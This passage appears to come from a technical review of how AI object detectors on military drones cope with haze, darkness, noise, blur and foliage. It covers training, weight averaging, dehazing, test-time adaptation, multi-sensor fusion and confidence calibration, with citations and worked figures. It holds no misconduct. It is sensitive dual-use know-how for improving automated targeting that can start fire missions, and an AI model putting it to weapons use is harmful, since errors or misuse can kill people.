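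The combined system runs the clean, noise and blur networks on the same picture. A small extra network estimates how reliable each one is, and the system averages their answers accordingly. It needs about 405 million weights instead of 135 million, which is a lot for a drone's computer to handle. A smaller version, with separate early layers but shared later ones, needed 164 million weights and was at least as accurate on the three image collections where the researchers tested it. Sharing the early layers instead worked much worse at a similar size, with 60 per cent mean accuracy against 77 on one collection. Adapting to noise and blur therefore seems to depend mostly on the early layers, where Pathak and colleagues later found that clean and pixelated images separate most clearly.

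A battlefield will also produce damage that nobody thought to include. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested this by leaving distortions out of the training. They trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday classes, so a network that guessed would be right about 6 per cent of the time. The experiment had three parts:

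- **One distortion.** Each network beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but often failed on others. A network that had trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to guessing on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. People find the two hard to tell apart.
- **Two distortions.** The researchers combined uniform noise with one other distortion. Accuracy rose on both and on a few that the training had left out, but these networks also trained for twice as long, which may explain most of the gain.
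- **All but one.** A single network learned to handle all eight distortions in its training. On the type of noise left out, it was right only 11 to 14 per cent of the time, while a network that had trained on that noise exceeded 70 per cent.

The two kinds of noise call for different remedies, even though they may look similar. A network can deal with salt-and-pepper noise by ignoring pixels that are pure black or white. This doesn't work on uniform noise, which alters every pixel by a moderate amount and has to be averaged out. That may be why so little of the training carried over, although the experiment didn't test this.

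Both studies used networks that are now old, and Geirhos and colleagues trained theirs on only about a fifth of ImageNet. Developers now start from models trained on far larger and more varied collections. In newer experiments, training on simulated damage helped a model with real driving videos in GRAPE-Bench, but training on simulated darkness hardly helped the AegisBench detector with real night photographs. Neither experiment tested a model on a kind of noise left out of its training, so they don't show whether a 2026 detector would fail as badly as ResNet-50 did. An army can find out for its own detector by training it on all but one of the degradations it expects, then testing it on the one left out.

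### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean images can also destroy robustness that a network already had. Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, studied detectors that had learned from ordinary colour photographs and then went through fine-tuning on civilian infrared images. Their remedy is to average the two versions of the detector, weight by weight:

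new weight = (1 − *λ*) × weight before + *λ* × weight after

With *λ* at 0.5, a weight that was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards becomes 0.4. The averaging needs no further training, and the new detector runs as fast as the old one. Averaging can work because the fine-tuned network started as a copy of the original, so each weight still has roughly the same role in both. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces one that doesn't work.

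The researchers tested the detectors on 14 kinds of simulated damage, none of which was part of the fine-tuning. The table gives average precision, out of 100, for Faster R-CNN on infrared surveillance pictures of pedestrians with the damage at its strongest:

| Test images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.2 | 93.7 | 96.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 59.2 | 67.5 | 86.7 |
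| Motion blur | 26.4 | 78.3 | 86.8 |
| Snow | 33.7 | 13.5 | 66.0 |
| Fog | 59.6 | 50.9 | 84.5 |
| Low contrast | 47.5 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| Mean of all 14 | 41.0 | 56.4 | 75.1 |

Fine-tuning raised the detector's score on clean images by more than 22 points but lowered its performance in snow, fog and low contrast. However, TNO's fully fine-tuned vehicle classifier did at least as well as the original at every level of snow, so fine-tuning doesn't always cause this loss. Averaging the original and fine-tuned models gave better results than either one on most kinds of image degradation and on clean images.

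Two other detectors, which both started at about 61, improved by similar amounts, to 76.5 and 73.7. On infrared pictures taken from a car, which were less badly damaged, the mean for Faster R-CNN rose only from 44.8 to 50.5.

The failure in low contrast is serious for military use, because a thermal image loses contrast whenever a parked vehicle is about as warm as the ground. Setting *λ* to 0.2, which keeps the model closer to the original detector, raised the low-contrast score from 10.6 to 50.6 but lowered the score on pixelated images from 85.1 to 66.3. To choose a good value of *λ*, engineers need test images with the kinds of damage they expect in the field.

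As a simpler precaution, Medeiros and colleagues also froze the detector's backbone and fine-tuned only the part that names objects and draws boxes. The detector then scored 91.8 on clean images and averaged 71.0 on damaged ones, compared with 93.7 and 56.4 after full fine-tuning. Changes to the backbone had therefore caused much of the lost robustness.

### Synthetic images where real ones are scarce

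When engineers have few clear pictures of a rare target to degrade, they can generate more. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes a test with 15 classes of military vehicle and 8 or 24 real photographs of each. The researchers fine-tuned FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, separately on each class's photographs, then added the pictures it generated to the training data for a detector, RF-DETR. With 8 real photographs per class, the generated pictures raised mAP by up to 8.0 points.

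The generated pictures combined what the 8 photographs showed with what FLUX.1 had learned about vehicles, light and landscapes from its earlier training, so they added no new observations of the vehicles. Training on them can teach a detector to recognise a tank against many backgrounds, but if none of the photographs shows the back of the tank, the generator has to invent it. The study addressed scarce data, so the gain may not carry over to haze or darkness.

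For thermal images, the generator also has to imitate heat and the camera. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) built 20,000 synthetic scenes for a project supported by the European Defence Fund. FLUX produced backgrounds that looked like thermal images, and 3D software placed up to three glowing drones in each scene. The researchers then added noise or blur to some of the images. The software recorded each drone's position, so nobody had to draw boxes around the drones by hand.

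The researchers trained several detectors on the synthetic scenes alone, on 100 real thermal images alone, or on the synthetic scenes followed by the real images. Every detector except Faster R-CNN did at least as well with the 100 real images as with the 20,000 synthetic ones. All of them did better with both in sequence than with the real images alone. The best detector trained in sequence, a large RF-DETR, scored an mAP of 0.713. Adding pictures of birds, to teach the detectors what isn't a drone, raised its score to 0.723, though the researchers warn that this difference could be due to chance.

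Liiv and colleagues also measured how the synthetic images differed from real ones. The added noise reproduced the grain of real thermal images fairly well. But real drones heat unevenly, and the strength of the edges within them varied more than four times as much as in the synthetic drones. The simulation also left out the automatic contrast adjustment of real thermal cameras, which differs between camera models. A few real images probably helped so much because the detectors could learn these properties from them.

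The researchers picked the 100 real images from a set of 2,700, using software that grouped similar pictures so that the selection would be varied. An army with only 100 images couldn't select for variety this way, so "only 100 real images" makes the task sound easier than it was.

The results are also weak evidence about poor images. The researchers discarded severely degraded frames from the real data, and in the synthetic scenes they made the drones glow more strongly against dark backgrounds to keep them visible. The training data therefore probably contained few drones that almost matched their background, the kind that the German thermal-camera study found especially easy to miss.

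### What the Army says about its training images

The US Army says it trains its AiTR models on images from a range of environments, but ExecutiveGov relayed this claim without test results. Varied environments help a model handle unfamiliar backgrounds, but don't necessarily help it handle poor image quality. A model could train on clear pictures from deserts, forests and towns and still fail in haze. To judge this training, an outsider would need to know how many of the images show haze, darkness or partly hidden vehicles, and how the model's recall and precision on such images compare with those of a model trained without them.

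Another ExecutiveGov report, citing Breaking Defense, gives a more concrete example from Ivy Sting, a series of exercises by the 4th Infantry Division. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said his soldiers had spent a week training the AiTR models to recognise hulks, "old vehicles that we shoot at", on a firing range. The software now labels a hulk as a tank, and that label starts a fire mission. According to Ellis, it works well on single targets, and later tests will include several at once.

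The one-week turnaround, like Maven's overnight retraining for Ukraine, suggests that an army can adapt a model quickly once it has pictures of the targets. But those pictures are easier to collect on a range, where the hulks don't move, nobody is hiding them, and soldiers can photograph them in any weather. Labelling hulks as tanks also suits an exercise better than a war. Maven's models in Ukraine couldn't tell intact tanks from destroyed ones, and a model trained with these labels is likely to make the same mistake, leading troops to fire at wrecks.

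## Restoring images, adapting models and adding sensors

An army that can't retrain its detector in time can still process each image before detection, adjust the model during use, or collect more information about the scene. The first two help only if the recorded image contains enough information to recognize the object. Another frame or a different sensor can supply information that the first image lacks.

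### Cleaning up the picture first

Restoration software makes a degraded image look clearer. It adds no information about the target, by the data-processing inequality, but it can help a fixed detector by making the image more like those in its training set. For example, brightening a dark frame can bring a network's features back into the range that its stored averages suit.

Denoising software averages each pixel with its neighbours, or with similar patches elsewhere in the picture. On the dusk vehicle, whose road wheels repeat every five pixels, averaging over three-by-three patches cuts independent noise to a third and leaves the wheels with about 54 per cent of their contrast. Averaging over five-by-five patches cuts the noise to a fifth but erases the wheels, because any five neighbouring pixels in a row cover one full cycle of light and dark. Trained denoisers average more selectively,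 but they can also remove faint texture as if it were noise.

Dehazing software reverses the haze formula:

*J* = (*I* − *A*(1 − *t*)) / *t*

As before, *I* is the recorded brightness, *J* the brightness in clear air, *A* the brightness of the haze and *t* the share of the target's light that gets through. The division by *t* restores the contrast but also multiplies the noise, by a factor of 7.4 in the hazy dusk frame. The software usually has to estimate *t* and *A* from the picture itself, and a wrong estimate can do more harm than the haze. With *A* at 200, the formula gives these grey levels:

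| Picture | Assumed *t* | Hull | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazy | 0.135 (correct) | 59 | 37 |
| Hazy | 0.10 | 10 | 0 |
| Clear | 1 (correct) | 60 | 40 |
| Clear | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Negative results become 0, which is black. In the last row, the software corrects for haze that isn't there and erases a plainly visible vehicle.

### When dehazing makes detection worse

Kumar and Chadha (2025), in *From Fog to Failure*, measured this kind of harm on civilian street scenes. They left two pretrained detectors unchanged and put dehazing software in front of them. One dehazer, AOD-Net, processes the whole picture. The other, their own AOD-NetX, concentrates on regions where a smaller, faster detector has found possible objects. Both dehazers had trained on simulated fog. The table gives mAP:

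| Detector and dehazer | Clear | Simulated fog | Real haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x alone | 0.564 | 0.485 | 0.666 |
| with AOD-Net | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.616 |
| with AOD-NetX | 0.490 | 0.615 | 0.530 |
| YOLOv8x alone | 0.524 | 0.495 | 0.698 |
| with AOD-Net | 0.610 | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| with AOD-NetX | 0.515 | 0.611 | 0.531 |

AOD-NetX raised YOLOv5x's score in simulated fog by 13 points but lowered it by 7 on clear pictures. Kumar and Chadha suspect that AOD-NetX distorts clear pictures because it was trained mainly on foggy ones. AOD-Net, however, helped YOLOv5x more on clear pictures than on foggy ones, although clear pictures have no fog to remove. Perhaps it altered the contrast or colours in a way that happened to suit the detector, in which case removing fog may explain only part of its benefit on foggy pictures.

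On real hazy photographs (the last column), both dehazers made both detectors worse, by 5 to 17 points. This is more worrying for an army than the clear-weather losses, which drew the researchers' attention. The paper's text says that AOD-Net generally helped YOLOv8 on new images, but its figures show a loss. AOD-NetX also has a weakness in principle, because a vehicle that the small detector misses in the fog gets less of the dehazing it needs.

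A dehazed picture can also be closer to the clear original but worse for detection. On a second set of hazy pictures, AOD-NetX's output scored higher than AOD-Net's on a standard measure of similarity to the clear originals (0.945 against 0.920), but YOLOv5x's detection score was lower on that output (0.568 against 0.633). *Improved Techniques for Learning to Dehaze and Beyond* (2018) had already warned that restoring a hazy image and detecting objects in it are often different goals.

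One precaution is to restore only the images that need it. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) describes software that estimates the density of the fog and then applies light, moderate or heavy dehazing. The paper reports better detection in both simulated and real fog. *BioDet* (2025) applies the same idea in factories, brightening only images with pixel values below 50. On a set of badly lit, cluttered images, its preparation steps improved detection by 13.6 and 17.3 per cent with two versions of the software. But those steps also cropped out the background, so the improvement can't be attributed to brightening alone.

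### Training restoration and detection together

Engineers can also train the restoration network to improve detection rather than appearance. They connect it to the detector, compute the detection loss on the restored image, and use that loss to adjust the weights of both networks. The restoration network then learns to keep whatever helps the detector, even if the image looks odd.

*AMIEOD* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with separate brightening on ExDark, a civilian collection of 7,363 photographs taken in poor light. The detector YOLOv3 scored an mAP of 76.5 out of 100 without brightening. Brightening the photographs separately, using four different methods, changed that score by between −0.8 and +0.6 points. Precision rose with all four methods, but recall fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points with three of them, meaning the detector missed more objects. One of the four,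 SCI, raised the mAP by 0.1 points when used separately and by 0.9 points when trained together with the detector. Other jointly trained methods raised it by up to 3.2 points.

AMIEOD itself combines three brightening networks, and its training works as follows:

1. Each network produces its own version of the dark picture.
2. The detector processes all three versions and the original, and the software computes the detection loss for each.
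3. The version with the lowest loss becomes a target, and the training moves the other versions towards it.
4. Once the brightening networks and the detector have finished training, a further network learns to predict from the dark picture which version will work best.

In use, the detector receives only the chosen version of the picture, which can be the unaltered original. AMIEOD raised the score by 5.6 points with YOLOv3, but by only 2.7 with YOLOv5s, 1.5 with a version of YOLOv9 and 0.5 with YOLOv7. Some of the gain may come from training the detector on four versions of every picture, which is a form of augmentation.

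Brightening images in a separate step may help little because it adds misleading detail. Huang and colleagues mapped which image areas influenced YOLOv3 and found that SCI often increased the influence of irrelevant background, which they suspect was due to artefacts in the brightened picture. *Towards Perfection* (2025) shows an ExDark scene in which a detector labelled a crumpled piece of paper as a cat after brightening by three methods. These selected examples don't show how often such errors occur. However, *Unifying Amplitude-Phase Coupling and Reliable Endogenous Priors for Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) reports that its method helps standard detectors on ExDark, partly because it avoids overexposing the areas around bright lamps.

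Restoration can start earlier, before the camera discards data. *UniISP* (2026) describes software that turns the sensor's raw readings into a picture for people and also passes features from them to the detector. The raw readings can hold faint differences that rounding and compression later remove, but the software has to run on the drone or receive far more data over the radio link.

A detector can also work without a restored image. DeCoDet, a detector for drone images in haze, estimates the distance to each part of the scene and adjusts its features accordingly. Levy Birkental and colleagues note that it beat its closest competitor by 1.5 per cent on real hazy images. But *HazyDet* (2024), the paper that introduced it, shows that DeCoDet still misses small targets seen from high up, and that distortion from fog sometimes causes it to mark objects that aren't there.

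Drone camera makers tend to advertise image enhancement by how the picture looks to a person. Neither Militarnyi's *Ukrspecsystems Drone Cameras Receive AI Video Processing Modes* nor the Kyiv Post gives a detector's recall or precision with and without the manufacturer's fog and dusk modes. Besides processing the picture, the dusk mode lengthens the exposure, which adds information but blurs anything that moves.

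### Adjusting the model during use

Test-time adaptation changes the model instead of the picture, using only the unlabelled images that arrive during a mission. The simplest method updates the averages and spreads that a convolutional network stores for normalisation:

1. Collect a batch of recent frames and run them through the network.
2. Measure the average and spread of each feature over the batch.
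3. Normalise with these new values, or with a mixture of the new and stored ones.
4. Run the detector again with all its other weights unchanged.

In the earlier example of a dark image, the new values restored a difference between vehicle and trees that the stored values had erased. But this works only if the batch is typical of the conditions. Suppose the operator zooms in until the vehicle fills most of the frame, which raises the feature's average from 0.10 to 0.14. With the same spread of 0.05, the vehicle's value of 0.15 then normalises to +0.2 instead of +1, so the network responds weakly to it. A larger batch doesn't necessarily help, because 30 frames from one second of video are nearly identical.

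Another method adjusts some of the network's weights to make its answers less uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the class scores:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

If a detector scores a vehicle 0.6 for "tank" and 0.4 for "lorry", the entropy is 0.67. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.33. The software computes the entropy for the current image, adjusts the chosen weights slightly to lower it, and runs the detector again.

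Lower entropy means more confidence, whether or not the answer is right. If the vehicle is really a lorry, raising the score for "tank" from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the error worse and removes the low score that might have made the operator doubt the result. If the software keeps the adjusted weights, the network is already more biased towards the wrong answer when it processes the next frame, so the error can grow.

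Belal, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *VLOD-TTA*, tried to limit this danger in vision-language detectors. One of them, YOLO-World, proposes about 8,400 candidate boxes per image. A real object tends to attract a dense cluster of overlapping boxes with the same label, so VLOD-TTA gives such clusters more weight when it minimises the entropy:

loss = Σ *w*ᵢ *H*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = (size of the cluster)^1.1

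In one example from the VLOD-TTA paper, 167 boxes clustered around a real person, with a top score of 0.14, and 45 boxes were labelled as a dog that wasn't there, with a top score of 0.15. Ordinary entropy minimisation raised the scores without regard to the clusters, and the detector falsely detected a dog. VLOD-TTA gave each "person" box about four times the weight of each "dog" box, and the detector found only the person. The method also starts with 16 descriptions of each class and keeps the quarter that best match the image.

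The table gives average precision, out of 100, for a small version of YOLO-World. BDD100K contains driving scenes, and the other rows below ExDark come from everyday photographs with simulated damage:

| Test images | No adaptation | Ordinary entropy minimisation | VLOD-TTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExDark (real low light) | 64.7 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| BDD100K | 22.0 | 21.7 | 24.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 16.9 | 20.5 | 22.9 |
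| Motion blur | 26.9 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| Fog | 70.4 | 71.1 | 73.2 |
| Low contrast | 41.3 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| JPEG compression | 26.1 | 36.8 | 40.2 |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | 34.0 | 37.7 | 39.6 |

VLOD-TTA improved the score for every corruption, but it recovered only about an eighth of the loss. The same detector scores 78.6 on undamaged versions of the photographs, and adaptation restored 5.6 of the 44.6 points it had lost. Training on fog recovered about two-thirds of the loss in the thinner fogs of the anti-drone test. That test used a different detector and task, but the comparison suggests that adaptation is a weak substitute for suitable training when training is possible.

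The method is poorly suited to distant vehicles. Belal and colleagues found that detectors draw few overlapping boxes around small objects, so the method gives those objects little weight. On street scenes with many small objects, the score rose by only 0.8 points. A detector could also draw a dense cluster of boxes around a boulder that looks like a vehicle, and the method would then strengthen the false detection.

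Adaptation is also slow, because the software has to compute how each adjustable weight affects the entropy. It slowed YOLO-World from 89 frames per second to 20, which is too slow to process every frame of ordinary drone video. Grounding DINO, a larger detector, went from 0.21 to 0.53 seconds per image on a powerful desktop graphics card.

Belal and colleagues adapted the model to one image at a time in their main tests. An earlier method, TTAOD-F, normally uses batches of four images and did worse when they gave it single images. Their own method, VLOD-TTA, gained a little accuracy with batches of four to eight, then lost a little with batches of more than 16.

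A detector that changes in use is also harder to approve. Evaluators normally test one fixed set of weights. If the weights depend on everything the camera has recorded since take-off, two drones with the same software can detect different objects in the same picture, and no test can cover every possible flight. VLOD-TTA avoids most of this problem because it restores the original weights after each image. Evaluators can then treat the detector and its adaptation step as one fixed program, though they still have to check how that program handles unusual images. If an army wants adaptation to build up over a flight, it would need to limit how much the weights can change, record every change, and let the operator restore the approved version.

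### Averaging several frames

Collecting more frames can help where processing a single image can't. Suppose the software aligns *k* frames and adds them together. The signal in each pixel is the same every time, so it grows *k* times. Independent noise partly cancels and grows only √*k* times. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore becomes:

SNR of *k* frames = (*k* × signal) / (√*k* × noise) = √*k* × SNR of one frame

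Dividing the total by *k* to get an average doesn't change the ratio. For one-millisecond exposures of a parked vehicle at dusk, the brightness difference between one hull pixel and the trees compares with the noise as follows:

| Frames | Time at 30 frames per second | Clear air | Haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0.3 seconds | 2.7 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 1 second | 4.9 | 0.66 |
| 55 | 1.8 seconds | 6.6 | 0.9 |

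After 55 frames, the hazy picture is as good as a single frame in clear air. The lowest possible error in telling apart the two vehicle types with and without a stowage box falls from 43 to 9 per cent. Matching a single clear frame at noon would take about 6,800 frames, or nearly four minutes of video.

These figures assume that the camera amplifies the signal before rounding it to grey levels. Otherwise, rounding can give the vehicle and the trees the same grey level in every frame, and averaging the frames cannot distinguish them. Strong compression can also remove the difference. The sensor's fixed-pattern noise partly averages out if the camera moves, because aligning the frames then puts the pattern on different parts of the scene.

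The frames that need alignment are difficult to align because noise and haze also obscure the landmarks the software uses. If alignment is typically off by about one pixel, averaging the frames removes more than half of the wheels' contrast but almost none of the hull's. Averaging may then help the operator find a vehicle but not identify it.

A moving target causes a bigger problem. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle crosses about 55 pixels in a second, more than its own length. If the software aligns the frames on the trees, the vehicle turns into a long, faint streak. Aligning them on the vehicle instead would require its speed and direction before the software has found it. The software can try many speeds and directions and look for a combination that produces a sharp object, but this takes more computing and makes it more likely that noise will be mistaken for a target.

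Combining frames taken from different positions can also reduce how much leaves obscure a target. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (Jain and Kothari, 2026) tested a method called Airborne Optical Sectioning. The drone photographs the same ground from many positions, and the software lines up the pictures at ground level and averages them. A person on the ground stays in the same place in every aligned picture, while the leaves above shift between pictures and blur in the average.

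When a drone photographs a person through trees from several positions, software can average the views. If leaves hide each point on the ground in 60 per cent of the views, the average keeps 40 per cent of the person's contrast and mixes in a smooth haze of leaf colour. With ten independent views, almost every point would be visible at least once, but averaging doesn't identify which views were clear. Jain and Kothari found that people were easier to see in the combined picture, but their forest was computer-generated and the software had the exact position of every camera. In a real forest, wind moves the leaves and the drone's position is uncertain.

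### Adding another kind of sensor

A sensor that doesn't rely on visible light may detect differences that an ordinary camera can't record. The head of a reconnaissance-drone project at the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries told RBC-Ukraine that thermal cameras show far less detail at night, but that a running engine, a dugout or a group of soldiers stands out strongly against cold ground. By day, ordinary video shows the landscape in detail, but netting or terrain can easily hide vehicles.

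When two sensors have independent noise, their evidence combines as follows:

*D* = √(*D*₁² + *D*₂²)

Here *D* is the brightness or temperature difference divided by the noise and multiplied by the square root of the number of pixels on the target. For the ordinary camera in dusk haze, *D* is 2.8. Suppose a thermal camera puts 65 pixels on the hull and receives a temperature difference half as large as its noise, which gives a *D* of 4.0. The lowest possible error in deciding whether a vehicle is there is 8 per cent with the ordinary camera, 2 per cent with the thermal camera and 0.7 per cent with both. If the hull is the same temperature as the ground, the thermal camera contributes nothing and the error with both is again 8 per cent.

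Moving the ordinary camera closer is sometimes a better way to get new information than adding a second sensor. Halving its distance to the vehicle, from two kilometres to one, would raise its *D* to about 16, because the vehicle would cover four times as many pixels and keep more of its contrast. Enemy air defences may make that impossible.

Software can merge the two pictures into one before detection, combine their features inside a network, or run a detector on each picture and compare the results. Merging is simple, but the merged picture can lose information that the originals held. Combining features preserves more but requires training on paired images. Both methods need the pictures to be closely aligned. For the dusk vehicle, an offset of 14 pixels would place all its heat above its visible hull. Comparing detections tolerates larger offsets, but it misses a vehicle that is too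 faint for either detector alone.

Huang and colleagues used only the visible pictures from M3FD, one of their collections, which pairs visible and thermal infrared pictures with shared labels. YOLOv3 scored 80.6 out of 100 for people and between 86.7 and 95.3 for the other five classes. They attribute the lower score mainly to people who stood out in infrared but were hardly visible in ordinary light. Thermal pictures would probably have helped to find those people, but they didn't test this.

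Jain and Kothari's forest study shows how limited the evidence for combined sensors still is. They merged visible and thermal pictures, some of them from a smartphone with both cameras, by splitting each picture into coarse and fine layers and selecting the most informative features. People looked clearer in shadow and behind some vegetation, but the study gives no detection scores for the merged pictures. Its headline mAP of about 0.83 is weak evidence of how well the method detects people under trees, because it comes from thermal pictures of road traffic and covers only the three best classes.

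The researchers also tried a laser scanner, which measures distance by timing reflections. They hid a white polystyrene rectangle, chosen because it reflects well, behind about 30 centimetres of vegetation. The scan took nine minutes and recorded 29.3 million points, but the rectangle didn't stand out reliably. A second scan through tree canopy mostly recorded the upper leaves. A different wavelength or a closer scanner might work better.

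Radar sends out its own radio waves, so it works in the dark, and waves much longer than a fog droplet pass through fog with little loss. Synthetic-aperture radar combines echoes from many points along a flight path to produce a detailed image. Jain and Kothari rate it as potentially able to penetrate foliage, but its cost, complexity and antenna size make it hard to fit on a small drone. A radar image looks very different from a photograph, so a detector for radar images needs separate training data. The transmissions can also reveal the drone's position.

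A second ordinary camera on another drone is cheaper to add and may have a clear view around a wall or tree. The software must then match objects between the two views, which is harder when similar vehicles stand close together.

### When a sensor fails or two sensors disagree

A network trained only on paired pictures can do worse when one camera breaks than a network designed for one camera, because a blank second picture is a distribution shift from its training data. Engineers can prepare for this by blanking one input at random during training. The system also needs a way to detect a failed camera, because a frozen picture can look normal.

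Systems that compare detections from different sensors need a rule for when those detections conflict. Suppose each camera's detector finds 80 per cent of vehicles and wrongly marks 5 per cent of empty patches, and the detectors' errors are independent. A failed camera produces no detections.

| Rule | Recall | Empty patches marked | Recall if one camera fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a detection from either camera | 96% | 9.8% | 80% |
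| Require both cameras to agree | 64% | 0.25% | 0% |

Requiring both detectors to agree suits a system whose false alarms could lead to an attack, but if one camera fails, the system stops reporting objects without warning. Averaging the detectors' scores is less strict but can hide a disagreement. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5, the same result as when both detectors are uncertain.

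Disagreement between sensors may be useful evidence. A tank that is visible in ordinary light but shows no heat may have been parked for hours, or it may be a decoy. Software that shows both results lets the operator consider those possibilities. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite recent anti-drone research on combining conflicting visible and thermal evidence, and on ignoring sensors when their output is too uncertain.

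In practice, errors from ordinary and thermal cameras are rarely independent, because the same weather can affect both. Fog droplets are often about as large as the wavelengths that thermal cameras record, so thick fog scatters heat radiation as well as visible light. When drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for 36 hours in 2018, fog and light rain reportedly made both types of camera much less effective. The police could not confirm whether the threat was still there. Adding a thermal camera to an ordinary one helps little in such conditions, but a radar might still work.

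Each remedy has different requirements and limits:

| Remedy | Needs | Costs | Cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate restoration | A good estimate of the degradation | Possible harm to clear images, false detail | Information the camera never recorded |
| Restoration trained with the detector | Labelled poor images | Retraining for each detector | Lost information |
| Test-time adaptation | Typical frames, or many overlapping boxes | Speed, harder approval | Lost information, confident errors |
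| Frame averaging | Accurate alignment, independent noise | Time over the target | Unpredictable motion, solid cover |
| A second sensor | Alignment, training data for both sensors | Weight, power, money | Conditions that defeat both sensors |

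## When to trust a detection from a poor image

How far a soldier should rely on a detection from a hazy image depends partly on the detector's accuracy, or how often it is right, and its calibration, or how closely its confidence scores match that rate. It also depends on fitness for the use, which means that errors are rare enough for the action that would follow. For example, if a detector gives every detection a score of 0.30 and 30 per cent of them are correct, it is perfectly calibrated. Its detections may justify sending a drone for a closer look, but not firing a missile.

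### The Air Force's missile finder

Defense One's 2021 report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a well-known military case of misplaced confidence. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, the Air Force first had an experimental target-recognition program search for one surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. It then had the program search for several missiles, using a different sensor that viewed them from almost directly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

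Simpson did not mention noise, haze, blur or darkness, so the case is not evidence about poor images. The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at the same time, so the test can't separate their effects, though the new angle is the obvious explanation. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a switch to different sensor data. The percentages are also rough, and Simpson did not specify whether 25 per cent was the share of detections that were correct or the share of missiles that the program found.

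### Calibration and the option of not answering

Calibration error puts a number on such a mismatch. An evaluator sorts detections into groups with similar scores, compares each group's average score with the share of its detections that are correct, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of detections in a group, *N* the total number, *a*ᵢ the share that are correct and *c*ᵢ the average score. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes on hazy frames:

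| Group | Boxes | Average score | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 20 | 0.90 | 70% | 0.20 |
| Medium scores | 80 | 0.60 | 30% | 0.30 |

The calibration error is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.28. If Simpson's figures were the average score and the share of correct detections, the Air Force program's error was at least 0.65.

A detector can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated in haze. Suppose that half of the boxes scoring about 0.80 come from clear frames, where 95 per cent are correct, and half from hazy frames, where 65 per cent are. Overall, 80 per cent are correct, so the calibration error is zero. But a soldier in haze will see 35 false boxes in every hundred, rather than the 20 expected from a score of 0.80. Evaluators therefore need to measure calibration separately for each condition. They also need to report recall, because a detector can miss nine vehicles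 in ten and still be perfectly calibrated on the boxes it draws.

Engineers can often correct the confidence scores without retraining the network. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the raw class scores by a constant before the final step converts them into confidence scores. If the raw score for "tank" is 2.2 higher than the one for "lorry", the confidence in "tank" is 0.90. Dividing by 2 cuts the lead to 1.1 and the confidence to 0.75. The top class stays the same. Engineers choose the constant using labelled images, so one chosen from images taken at noon may be wrong for images taken at dusk.

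In selective prediction, the software answers only when its confidence is above a chosen level. Evaluators report its coverage, which is the share of cases that get an answer, and the error rate among those answers. In the hazy example, keeping only the high-scoring boxes raises the share that are correct from 38 to 70 per cent. But coverage is only 20 per cent, and the discarded boxes include 24 real vehicles, compared with 14 in the boxes that remain.

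Having the software decline to answer when a score falls below a threshold works only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but if right and wrong answers all score about 0.90, no threshold can separate them. The software also needs to show where it has declined, for example by marking that part of the frame as undecided, because an operator may take an empty screen to mean that nothing is there.

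### Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar images

Nothing in the calculation of a confidence score checks whether the network has trained on similar images. Many detectors compute the score for each class as:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

where *z* is the raw score. Suppose *z* for "tank" is three times the value of some feature, and that the feature stayed between −1 and +1 in training. A clear picture of a tank with a value of 1 gets a score of 0.95. If a fuel truck seen from a strange angle produces a value of 3, it gets 0.9999. The score is highest where the network has the least evidence, because the formula simply extends the trend it learned.

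Training also encourages high scores. The usual loss is 0.105 when the correct class scores 0.90 and only 0.010 when it scores 0.99, so the algorithm keeps raising scores for images that the network already gets right. The loss is calculated only on training images, so training doesn't penalise high scores on images unlike them. If a classifier's scores must add up to one and its only classes are "tank" and "lorry", it gives a picture of a barn at least 0.50 for one of them.

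Poor image quality often lowers the scores instead, as it did when the score for the vehicle at dusk fell from 0.91 to 0.34. A low score is then a useful warning, but the detector gives a score only when it draws a box. If the image is severely degraded, the detector may not draw one, and Becker and colleagues point out that detectors often report the absence of objects with high confidence.

### Judging the image instead of the objects

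Their remedy, the degradation manifold, measures how far an image is from the clean images a detector normally handles. It uses the small extra network described earlier and works as follows:

1. Take two unrelated clean pictures and apply the same random sequence of degradations to both, such as blur followed by compression.
2. Train the extra network to turn the detector's features for each picture into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for the two pictures and different lists for pictures with other degradations.
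3. Average the lists for many clean pictures to get a reference point.
4. In use, compute the new image's distance from that reference, and warn the operator if it exceeds a threshold.

The two pictures in a pair have the same damage but different content, so the extra network can match them only by learning what the damage looks like. It runs beside the detector and does not change its detections. Engineers set the warning threshold on clean images, so that only a chosen share of those images trigger a false warning.

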